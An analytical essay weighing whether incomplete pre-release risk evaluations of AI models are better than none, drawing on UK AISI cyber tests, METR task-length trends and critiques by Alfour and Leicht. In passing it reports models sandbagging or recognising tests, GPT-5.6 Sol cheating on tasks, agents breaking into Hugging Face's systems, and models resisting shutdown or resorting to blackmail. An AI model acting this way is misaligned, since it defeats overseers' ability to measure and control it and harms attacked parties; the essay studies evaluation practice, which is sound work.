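# Whether imperfect risk tests of AI models are better than no tests

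## What a pre-release test can and cannot show

A pre-release test of an AI model is meant to show, before the public gets access, whether the model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. Developers need such tests because models develop abilities during training that nobody specified. Developers learn what a model can do by trying it out, though Barnett and Thiergart (2024) remark in *Declare and Justify* that this does not always reveal its abilities.

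Most of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, such as find software flaws or help with a laboratory protocol. Capability differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. A model may be able to break into a computer network but never try unless someone asks.

Companies and governments use the results of pre-release tests to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, although everyone involved concedes that the tests miss things. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, judges current methods unreliable for measuring both what a model can do and what it tends to do. It adds that reliable testing before release had become harder over the preceding year. Policymakers may leave society exposed if they wait for better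 evidence, but they may entrench rules that do not work if they act on what they have.

### From a threat to a decision

To test models' cyber capabilities, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" and has had many models attack it. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

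Testers start by naming a threat. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise starting even earlier, with the decision the result is meant to inform, because this narrows the list of threats. An official responsible for one state with no nuclear plants, for example, doesn't need a nuclear scenario. Testers then work out which ability would make the critical difference to an attacker. In AISI's case, the threat is someone who already has access to a company's network and leaves the rest of the attack to a model, so the critical ability is carrying out a long attack. AISI also tests hacking skills one at a time, and Mythos Preview succeeded on the expert-level exercises 73% of the time, but a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

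Testers cannot responsibly let a model attack a real company, so they choose a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. The Last Ones is a simulated network of about 20 machines on four subnets, with a 32-step path from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The simulation is easier than most real targets because it has no active defenders and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. CAISI (2026), the American counterpart of the British AISI, adds in a joint assessment with AISI that the builders deliberately put a way through the network, which no real company does.

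Proxy tasks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that submitted the right answer to a hacking exercise without using the test environment. The exercise had been in its training data.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual setup for The Last Ones, in which the model works in a loop of reasoning and action, with a standard kit of hacking software, and may use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Testers often want the safeguards off too, since a model's refusal to attack reveals little about whether it could. AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so the result is evidence of the model's capability,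 not of its propensity to attack without being told to.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the entire path, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when the token budget ran out, and AISI expects that a bigger budget would have improved it further. The measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do for an attacker who can buy more tokens.

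A test score means little until someone has decided what score indicates danger. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind sets this threshold. The company defines the level of ability at which misuse could occur and maps that level to a score on its tests. A result above the threshold is called a flag because it indicates danger, and a result in which the testers found no danger is called clean. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because disagreement about what counts as dangerous does far more damage once the score is known.

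Their own illustration is a model whose code spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. If a model succeeds at that rate and the attempts are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of failing ten times in a row. A real test had a similar result. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones, and it completed the test once in ten attempts. CAISI concluded from this success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. If one in ten is its true rate, a repeat of the whole test would show no success about a third of the time. Counting completed steps makes the result less dependent on chance. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, so it would have shown some capability even if all ten attempts had failed.

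The last step is to act on the results. In Barnett and Thiergart's scheme, if a model can do the proxy tasks, the developer makes a response fixed in advance, such as withholding release or stopping further training, until it has dealt with the risk. Anthropic, acting on its own findings, kept Mythos Preview from general release and started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch brought no catastrophe. That reply concerns whether Anthropic overreacted and does not refute the finding that the model could take over the simulated network.

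### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models and have the fullest access to them. They know the training data, the problems that came up during development and the scores on internal tests, and they never share much of this outside the company.

Two government bodies do comparable work from outside the developers: AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026, CAISI was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major US developers give the centre early access under voluntary agreements. By May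 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

METR and Apollo Research are the best-known testers outside government and industry. METR studies catastrophic risks from models that act autonomously, while Apollo looks for dangerous capabilities and for systems whose aims differ from their makers'. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a hostile essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, says that developers decide whether and when outside testers get access, and what they may disclose. It quotes METR's chief executive as saying that confidentiality agreements had left the organisation without formal authority to alert anyone to a concern.

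### Reading a clean result

A completed attack shows that the model can carry out that attack in that setting. A failure is harder to interpret because it has many possible explanations. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates a site with industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, since it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and the test had therefore revealed little about its ability to attack the rest. The warning proved sound a month later, when a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI post quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

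A developer who wants to release a model on the strength of a clean result needs a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The simplest kind, which Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call an inability case, holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. Behind it stands the thought that if the testers could not do damage with the model, nobody else can. Shah and colleagues themselves call this naive on its own, because an attacker may try much harder than the testers did. There are several other ways for it to go wrong, and together they make up the blind spots of pre-release testing:

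- Testers may overlook a threat altogether, including one that a model could discover and no human has thought of.
- A model may fail the proxy task and still do the real damage, by a route that the proxy task does not contain.
- Elicitation may be weak, so that others later get more out of the model than the testers managed.
- The model may behave differently under test, through sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or because of evaluation awareness (its recognition that it is being tested).
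- The system may change after the test, for instance when the developer ships a newer version or users connect it to new tools.
- Harm may occur before release, if thieves steal the model or it breaks out of its containment during development.

Even a flawless test just before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. Developers try to address this by testing during training for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet predict whether precursor capabilities would give any warning, or how far in advance.

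### What happens to an untested model

Whether an imperfect test is better than none depends on what happens to untested models by default. The developer may release them anyway or withhold them until someone has grounds to release them, and the answer can be opposite in the two cases.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a dangerous model, and *f* its false alarm rate, the probability that it flags a safe one. Suppose the decision-maker releases the model after a clean result and holds it back after a flag.

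| | Probability that a dangerous model goes out | Probability that a safe model goes out |
|---|---|---|
| No test, default is release | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| No test, default is holding back | 0 | 0 |
| The test decides | *p*(1 − *s*) | (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) |

The bottom row is the same whichever default applied before, but the row to compare it with changes. Where untested models are released anyway, a test with any sensitivity reduces the release risk from *p* to *p*(1 − *s*), but false alarms keep some safe models from being released. Where untested models are withheld, the same test raises that risk from zero to *p*(1 − *s*), because the dangerous models it misses are released, but the public can use most of the safe ones. There are also intermediate defaults, such as giving access to a few selected organisations.

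Under voluntary agreements like those in the United States, a developer may release a model that no government has tested, so the default is release even without an outside test. The ControlAI adviser thinks this default is wrong and that developers should be allowed to continue their research only after proving it will not kill everyone. Much of the disagreement over testing is about which default in the table to start from.

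The table also assumes that introducing a test changes nothing else, so developers keep up their security and legislators work as hard on regulation as they would without it. If a clean result gives false reassurance, leading people to relax their precautions more than it justifies, then having a test compares less favourably with having none, even where the default is release.

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim grants that evaluations mislead but still finds them far better than the common alternative, which is making policy without evidence. The ControlAI adviser's essay argues that incomplete tests can do harm, because they draw effort away from regulation and leave the public to prove that models are dangerous when companies should have to prove them safe. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can warn of danger, and that testers should probably run them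 even when the tests' assumptions lack support. But until someone has justified those assumptions, they say, a clean result is no argument that a model is safe.

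## The case that incomplete tests are better than none

People can support incomplete tests and still see serious faults in them. Manheim, who makes the case most bluntly, spends the first half of his essay on what is wrong with evaluations. Scores shift with the exact version of the model, the prompt and the surrounding software, and they can shift between runs even when testers hold all of that fixed. The questions have often appeared in newer models' training data. Comparisons with human performance depend on whether the humans were experts or undergraduates, and on how long they had. Manheim also works on these faults. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces him as head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, a project to build agreement on good testing practice.

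Manheim names two errors: trusting evaluations and ignoring them. Some people predicted that AI would never match humans at a particular task, were wrong, and then looked for new reasons to dismiss what models can do. Others predicted that superhuman general AI would exist by now, and some of them insist that current models prove them right. He thinks both groups are ignoring imperfect but useful evidence.

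Since nobody has a complete test, he compares incomplete tests with what policymakers would otherwise rely on, which might be "vibes", a general argument against regulating, or a decision to let the industry regulate itself. He calls this "evidence-free policymaking". Without a test, someone still decides whether to release a model, and that person has some estimate of the danger, even if only a hunch.

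A regulator who accepts this argument could still demand too much evidence before acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy delayed regulation and protected industry. They want regulators to aim first at learning about AI risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harms, so a legislature could act before anyone is harmed.

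### What a result needs before anyone can use it

Manheim sets three requirements for a useful result. The first is information about what the testers did, who they were, how they did it and what they found. He calls the current reporting "a mess", because many companies publish too little and some reports omit even the version of the model. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most left out details such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. Access matters a great deal when a test finds no dangerous ability, because the safeguards on the public product may have hidden an ability the model has.

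A developer can train a model on a published test, so more disclosure is not always better. Manheim accepts that some audits must therefore stay private, which makes their methods harder for the public and policymakers to check.

He also asks for context, because readers need to know what an ability implies, how it has changed since earlier versions, and whether the test measures what it is supposed to. Most officials would learn little from Kimi K3's score on The Last Ones without CAISI's explanation of the threat to real companies.

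The remaining requirement is that a result can change a decision. Manheim concedes that "information that doesn't change what anyone does is in a formal sense valueless". If a developer would release a model whatever the test found, the test costs money and improves nothing. He sees progress in companies' safety frameworks and in legal requirements, but adds that evaluations are changing faster than the frameworks for using them. His claim is therefore narrower than his title, *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, because he holds that a test is worth having when people know what it measured and have some plan for the result.

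### "Necessary but not sufficient"

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early statement of the case. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and noted that very few existing tests were designed to detect such risks. One exception was a test that a group called ARC Evals ran on GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release, to see whether the models could spread and sustain themselves without human help.

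Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation a "necessary but *not sufficient*" strategy for dealing with extreme risks. They thought it was necessary because developers cannot reliably foresee which harmful abilities a model will acquire, but that developers would also need other ways of finding risks and a wider commitment to safety. They also warned that people might trust the results too much and deploy risky models "under a false sense of security".

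A government or company that withholds every AI model by default does not need risk tests, but it does need them once it wants to release some models and withhold others, as all the leading developers do.

### What even a poor test can tell

A test can establish that a model has one ability even if it misses others. AISI's finding about Mythos Preview holds however many other abilities the testers overlooked, provided that the model did not cheat or recall a memorised answer. Shevlane and colleagues proposed acting on such findings by treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. A developer following this rule doesn't need to determine how the model tends to behave before taking precautions.

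Manheim also cites the saying that "the most valuable data point is the first one". A standard statistical calculation supports it. Suppose an official's uncertainty about a model's ability has a variance of 1, and each test has an independent, normally distributed error whose variance is also 1. The variance left after *n* tests is 1/(1 + *n*). One test cuts it from 1 to 1/2, a second to 1/3 and a third to 1/4, so the first test removes more uncertainty than the next few combined. If the tests share a fault, such as weak elicitation, the calculation fails, and repeating them makes the official more confident in the same wrong number.

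An error shared by all the measurements distorts a trend less than it distorts a single result. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human. METR estimated that this length was doubling between one and four times a year. It argued that even a tenfold error in the measurements would change the predicted arrival of an ability by only about two years.

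This is because a constant error moves the whole curve up or down without changing its rate of growth. If the true length doubles every *d* months and every measurement is wrong by the same factor *k*, the predicted date is wrong by *d* × log₂ *k* months. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so METR's two years correspond to a doubling roughly every seven months. The same error would shift the date by only ten months at four doublings a year, and by about 40 months at one doubling a year. A government planning several years ahead could tolerate a ten-month error more easily than a 40-month one.

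This works only while *k* stays the same from one model to the next. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which was where the leading models were in 2025, and that the topics were public. A developer could train for those topics, perhaps unintentionally, and so inflate its newest model's score but not those of older models. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more generally that the benchmark's design is not good enough to justify how much people rely on it.

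The error did change in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. Counting them as failures gave a task length of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or more than two and a half years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

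METR considered none of the figures robust. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far above the state of the art. That may well be right, but an estimate that relies on the trend is not new evidence that the trend continues. METR was also running out of hard tasks, since only five of its 228 were designed to take 16 hours or longer. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had recommended a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could see abilities approaching a danger threshold.

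### Effects on developers and institutions

A test can influence a developer before anyone runs it. Suppose the developer would lose an amount *L* if the test flagged its model as dangerous, for example through a delayed release, and would have to spend *c* to make a dangerous model safe. Making the model safe lowers the probability of a flag from the test's sensitivity *s* to its false alarm rate *f*. The developer therefore expects to save money by making the model safe whenever *c* is less than (*s* − *f*)*L*. Even a test that misses many dangerous models can create this incentive if *L* is large enough.

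There is little direct evidence that AI tests have this effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model family, treats all three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards adapted to each model's abilities. The report shows a company matching precautions to its assessment of a model, but not how much less OpenAI would have done without the prospect of a test.

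The same incentive can push a developer to improve the score without making the model any safer, if that costs less than *c*. Shevlane and colleagues compared this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company built cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. They advised testers to keep some evaluations private. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a game-theoretic paper on capability leaderboards, which similarly concludes that private tests chosen at random give developers a reason to improve their models broadly, because they cannot prepare for particular questions. This should also apply to safety tests, provided the private questions cover the dangers that matter.

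Testing also trains the people needed for later rules. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on transport, aerospace and drug development to argue that a field has to refine its measurements repeatedly and build institutions to do so. On this view, an early test can be worth running even if its result is poor, because the testers learn how to build a better one.

Some of those institutions now exist. Shevlane and colleagues described outside auditing as under-developed in 2023. By 2026 government bodies from nine countries and the European Union had formed a network for AI measurement, and UK AISI (2026) reports that the network had completed its first guidance on best practice. METR has released its software for running large evaluations, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the intended users include at least one government unit. AI Evaluation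 Consensus issued its first guidance in June, after a public consultation and several rounds of expert opinion.

The new guidance still leaves out much of what a regulator would want. NAAIMES (2026), the government network's document, excludes red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems of testing agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks). Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, call current evaluation practices "strikingly thin" and want governance to rest on continuing evaluation with a basis in law. A legislature could hardly require such evaluation without trained testers and a standard for judging their work.

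### If nobody acts on the results

Under Manheim's own condition, most of these benefits disappear if nobody uses the results. A demonstrated attack is still real and a trend may still be accurate, but neither prevents any harm. The effect on developers also disappears, because *L* is zero when a flag has no consequences for them. Publishing the results can keep *L* above zero, since customers or insurers may react even if the regulator does not.

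People other than the developer may also act on evidence about models' behaviour. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, lawmakers called reports of AI agents scheming to cheat tests and hacking real companies a "warning shot". The statement did not itself change any rules, but it shows that such evidence had reached people who can write them.

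Of the benefits of incomplete tests, institution-building depends least on whether anyone acts on today's results. A team can learn from tests that its government ignores and use the skill under a later government. The value of that skill then rests on a guess that the later government will pay attention, and will do so soon enough for the skill to matter.

### If dangerous models are better at passing

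The argument faces a harder problem if the most dangerous models are also the most likely to pass. Evaluation awareness could cause this. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) represents the situation as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may have aims its makers did not intend. The AI gains only if the evaluator deploys it and it then takes its preferred action.

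An AI that can tell a test from deployment can behave well in the test and misbehave in deployment. An AI that cannot tell them apart has to follow the same strategy in both. If it behaves well with probability *q* each time, its chance of passing one test and then misbehaving in deployment is *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one in four. A test can therefore restrain a model that does not recognise it, even if the same test would be useless against a model that does.

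A test's sensitivity may fall as models improve, because better models may be better at recognising tests. If a fraction *h* of dangerous models recognise the test and pass it, and the test flags the others with probability *s*₀, its overall sensitivity is (1 − *h*)*s*₀. If *h* rises from one generation to the next, a sensitivity measured on last year's models would be too high for this year's.

When models may be hiding their abilities, the abilities they do demonstrate remain good evidence, though testers will collect fewer demonstrations from the models that matter most. A low first score becomes ambiguous, because a weak model and a strong one that is hiding its ability can get the same score. Scores may also level off over time while ability keeps growing. Shevlane and colleagues feared that testing could even make the problem worse, because if developers kept discarding models that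 failed, the field would end up selecting training methods that produce deceptive ones. Experienced testers are still useful because they can look for the deception itself, for example by examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

If developers would have released their models without testing, even a test that every dangerous model passes leaves the risk of a dangerous release unchanged. The risk rises only if people relax other precautions or delay regulation because the test exists, as critics of testing say they do.

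## The case that incomplete tests can do more harm than good

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is the fullest statement of the view that testing delays regulation. The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong on 12 March 2026, credited to PranavG and Gabriel Alfour. Alfour, the ControlAI adviser, also co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture, and he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI will most likely ruin everything. He would give evaluation work no further money or attention, and he finds it plausible that someone should stop it altogether.

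He criticizes Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AISI for the effect of their work on politics and for their dependence on the companies whose models they test. He hardly disputes their measurements.

Leicht shares some of these worries in *The AI Eval Political Economy* but wants evaluations to be central to AI policy. He says no jurisdiction then required a model to achieve particular test results before release. He was probably writing in late 2024 or soon after, since he treats OpenAI's o1 as a recent model.

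### Testing in place of regulation

Alfour starts from a document in which Apollo explained how its work was supposed to reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and would also require action after a worrying result. Alfour answers that "there is no such regulation". He adds that, as far as he knows, no outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained a model before deployment. Anthropic later decided to withhold Mythos Preview, but it acted on its own findings, so the decision doesn't contradict him.

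If he is right so far, outside tests achieve little. His case that they do harm also depends on the claim that testing crowds out regulation. The people and money available for reducing extinction risk are limited, and he believes evaluation takes a large share that would otherwise go into campaigning for binding rules. He says evaluators avoid talking about extinction, which makes their organisations comfortable for staff and funders who worry about it privately. His evidence is a web search for "extinction", which found no results on AISI's site, one on Apollo's and two on METR's.

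A sympathetic commenter under the essay suggests that evaluation also appeals to people because explaining facts offends nobody and avoids the fights that come with campaigning for regulation. Leicht likewise attributes some of the political success of evaluations to their apparent scientific neutrality and the light burden they place on industry. *What's the deal with evals*, a short forum post, describes funders as "particularly enchanted" with them. These are all impressions of evaluation's popularity, and they don't show what the people drawn to it would do otherwise. An engineer who left METR might join either ControlAI or a developer.

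Some notation helps to show how much crowding out the argument needs. Let *r*₀ be the probability that a legislature passes a binding law if nobody tests models voluntarily, and *r*₁ the probability if people do. The law would prevent a fraction *g* of dangerous releases. Without a law, voluntary tests would prevent a fraction *v*. The expected fraction prevented is *r*₀*g* without voluntary testing and *r*₁*g* + (1 − *r*₁)*v* with it, so voluntary testing does net harm when

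(*r*₀ − *r*₁)*g* > (1 − *r*₁)*v*.

Suppose, for illustration, that voluntary tests lower the chance of a law from 30% to 25%, and that the law would prevent 80% of dangerous releases. The tests then have to prevent a little over 5% of dangerous releases to make up for the loss. If they prevent none, as Alfour more or less believes, any reduction in the law's chances makes them harmful.

Several commenters disagree with him and think testing makes a law more likely. One calls regulation a chicken-and-egg problem, because legislators find it hard to pass a rule before anyone has worked out the technical details of carrying it out. Legislators could instead create a broad agency and let it work out the details later, but that takes more political will and might produce only a slow bureaucracy. Another commenter points out that any rule constraining AI companies needs a means of enforcement,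 and if testers already exist, the law only has to require companies to cooperate with them. Testing capacity may also raise *g*, since a ban on dangerous models achieves little if nobody can identify them.

Neither side offers much evidence on *r*₀ or *r*₁. A commenter says that evaluators were often instrumental in getting existing laws passed, but gives no example. Alfour instead recommends direct advocacy, in which campaigners tell lawmakers and the public about extinction risk and the need to ban superintelligence. In the comments on his companion essay, *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, a defender of ControlAI's approach points to briefings for more than 150 British representatives and two debates in the House of Lords. A critic replies that the 35 members of parliament who signed ControlAI's statement are not good evidence that the approach works. The briefings show that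 campaigners can get lawmakers' attention without help from METR or Apollo, but not that moving METR's budget to ControlAI would produce a law.

Alfour also objects only to testing as a routine step before release, since he is willing to use test results in campaigns. He writes that ControlAI now tends to use a report by the research group Palisade on models that resist shutdown, and Anthropic's results on models that resort to blackmail, both of which came from testing models.

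Commenters corrected Alfour most directly on his statement about the law. One lists the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and laws in Texas and South Korea, and another says that the EU's code of practice for the largest models requires outside evaluation. Alfour answered the first commenter on other points but not this one. He was wrong if he meant that no law deals with outside testing. But Apollo assumed two things, and a law can require an audit without requiring anyone to act on the findings.

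### The burden of proof

In 2023 leading AI experts warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Alfour observes that they disagree about most other things, including how likely extinction is, when it might happen and what counts as AGI, the human-level AI that many of them expect. He takes this as a sign that the field is immature and that nobody in it knows enough to be bold. If experts reasonably disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, he thinks it should be paused until the company running it has proved beyond a shadow of doubt that it will not.

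He believes evaluators reverse this principle, because their approach lets development continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. He notes that AISI describes its evaluations as less than comprehensive and says it does not intend to designate any system as "safe". On his account, nobody establishes that a system is safe, because the public's testers cannot and the companies do not have to.

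One commenter objects that evaluators could not have reversed the burden of proof, because it already fell on people who wanted restrictions. In common-law countries, he argues, a company may do whatever the law does not forbid, and anyone who wants a restriction has to persuade legislators. He compares AI with medicines in the United States, where manufacturers could once sell drugs without proving anything about them. By 1962 they had to show that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. He attributes the change to public outcry over a disaster and to the groundwork laid by earlier, weaker rules, and he would like evaluations to lay that groundwork for AI.

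The commenter is right about the history, since the burden lay with the public before METR or Apollo existed. His analogy is less comforting about the future, because Congress gave the drug regulator its full powers after a disaster that the country could recover from, and Alfour is worried about one that nobody could recover from.

A weaker version of Alfour's claim is more plausible. Testing may make it easier to leave the burden of proof where it is, because a government that tests models can appear to be supervising them. This depends partly on how the testers describe a clean result. AISI's disclaimer helps, because it makes it hard for a company to present AISI's work as a certificate of safety. Testing also doesn't determine who has to prove what, since a regulator could use the same test either to stop only the models that fail or to refuse every model whose developer has not made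 a convincing case.

### Testers and the companies they depend on

Alfour gives two kinds of evidence that evaluators are not independent. First, insiders have told him that they cannot criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to the models. He doesn't name the insiders, so readers cannot check this, but it fits what METR's chief executive has said about working under confidentiality agreements. Second, evaluators' websites display the companies they work with as "partners", which Alfour sees as a sign of dependence.

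Alfour also cites staff and funding ties between testers and developers. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Apollo's early funder, Open Philanthropy, had also funded OpenAI. Alfour accepts that having a few senior people from industry can be good. But he thinks that with this much overlap, testers share developers' blind spots, need their findings to seem reasonable to friends at the companies, and could damage their careers by criticizing the companies publicly.

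Commenters objected much more to the second kind of evidence than to the first. One compares the overlap to the movement of staff between Wall Street and American financial regulators, who hire from the industry because few people understand financial systems. He would rather judge evaluators by their decisions, and he thinks the fear of losing access is a much better criticism. Another objects to Alfour's mention of a former American official who had been a housemate of Anthropic's chief executive, because they had lived together nine years earlier. Alfour replies that companies conceal what they do, so outsiders must rely on weaker evidence that is harder to fake.

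Such connections make shared assumptions more likely, but they are almost no evidence of whether a particular result is sound. The risk of losing access is more serious because it gives a tester a reason to withhold a particular finding. Some testers still publish, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but outsiders can't know how many findings testers decided not to publish.

A company can also limit a review by agreeing its scope with the reviewers in advance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a review that took place after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI said in its own report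 that complex cheating had increased during a training run and that training had then reinforced it.

Some evaluators are trying to reduce their dependence on AI companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026, refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three others. In August it published an account of a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. Both sides approved the code before the test ran on encrypted data. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

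The method removes one reason for a developer to refuse access, the fear of losing its secrets, and prevents the developer from training on the questions. But MINT Research reports that the machine belonged to Google, and that Google's own services signed the check that the machine was running the agreed code. AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the results, and the public saw no safety score. An evaluator can therefore have much better technical protection than METR or Apollo usually gets and still give the public no results to act on.

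Leicht also thinks evaluators are too entangled, but he worries about their ties to the AI safety movement. Many evaluators get money from the same sources as the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so opponents can say these groups are lobbying for their sister organisations' income. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in Gray Swan, a commercial evaluation company, while he was helping to draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Leicht thinks this conflict of interest had already weakened political support by the time it ended.

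He would turn evaluators into ordinary businesses with no policy aims, and have governments and civil society order the tests. This would weaken the accusation of lobbying. It would also answer Alfour's objection, as long as the customers were not developers, whom testers would then have a commercial reason to please. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has raised two possible ways to avoid that problem: a common fund paid for by the industry, and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

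### Alarming results that nobody acts on

Leicht argued that each time a developer publishes a worrying result and releases the model anyway, people learn that such results do not matter. If the results at the time showed serious present danger, releasing the models was a scandal, and evaluators should have been demanding that developers stop. If they showed only where the technology was heading, as Leicht believed, the dramatic publicity was overblown. He expected evaluators to lose credibility either way, and he warned that wider use of evaluations could make things worse while no rules were attached to them.

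His example is o1, which OpenAI released after evaluators raised concerns about it. He imagined a later debate in which opponents of regulation pointed out that no harm had followed. He calls that argument a false equivalence, but it is partly sound, and how sound depends on what the warning meant.

Suppose an official thinks a tester's alarms are equally likely to be meaningful or empty, and that a meaningful alarm implies a one-in-five chance of serious harm after release. The tester raises four alarms, the models are released, and no serious harm follows. The chance of this outcome is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, if the alarms are meaningful and close to 100% if they are empty, so the official's trust in the alarms should fall from 50% to about 29%. If each meaningful alarm had implied only a 1% chance of harm, trust would fall only to 49%. Harmless releases are also weaker evidence against the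 tester if the developer added safeguards after the warning. An official who doesn't know the implied probability of harm or what safeguards were added can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the tester.

As a partial remedy, Leicht wants each evaluation to end in a recommendation, on a scale from no release to release without limits, and to state whether the finding concerns the present model or future ones. Someone other than the testers could write this part. People could then check later whether a warning had been a false alarm. He concedes that his proposal would push testers beyond measurement and into judging what society should accept.

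He doesn't measure habituation, and the evidence since then is mixed. The state legislators who issued the "warning shot" statement were evidently still listening after years of alarming results. But they were reacting to attacks on real companies, so their alarm doesn't show that officials still pay attention to bad laboratory scores.

Publicity makes the problem worse by rewarding dramatic results. Leicht says a headline about a model that *could* deceive its makers is nearly as good whether the model does so in 1% of trials or 50%. Developers also benefit, because a frightening ability suggests a powerful product, and they can favour such findings through the access they give and the results they feature in their safety reports. Leicht expects this to push evaluators towards tests of capability and away from tests of propensity, which take more explaining. Transformer's *Are AI scheming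 evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI evaluations in many fields, which found that papers often "make greater claims than the evidence warrants". This is consistent with Leicht's account, although careless methods could produce the same pattern without any influence from the press. AISI researchers who had criticised tests that look for scheming wanted the work to continue with better methods.

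Leicht also observes that people read the same finding in opposite ways, which he calls the "rabbit-duck problem" after the drawing that looks like either animal. Most results have the form "the model did *x* under conditions *y*". Worried readers focus on *x* and sceptics on *y*. In AISI's test of Mythos Preview, *x* was the completed attack, and *y* included the instruction to attack and the absence of defenders. Both groups would be right, and neither would have to change their mind about regulation.

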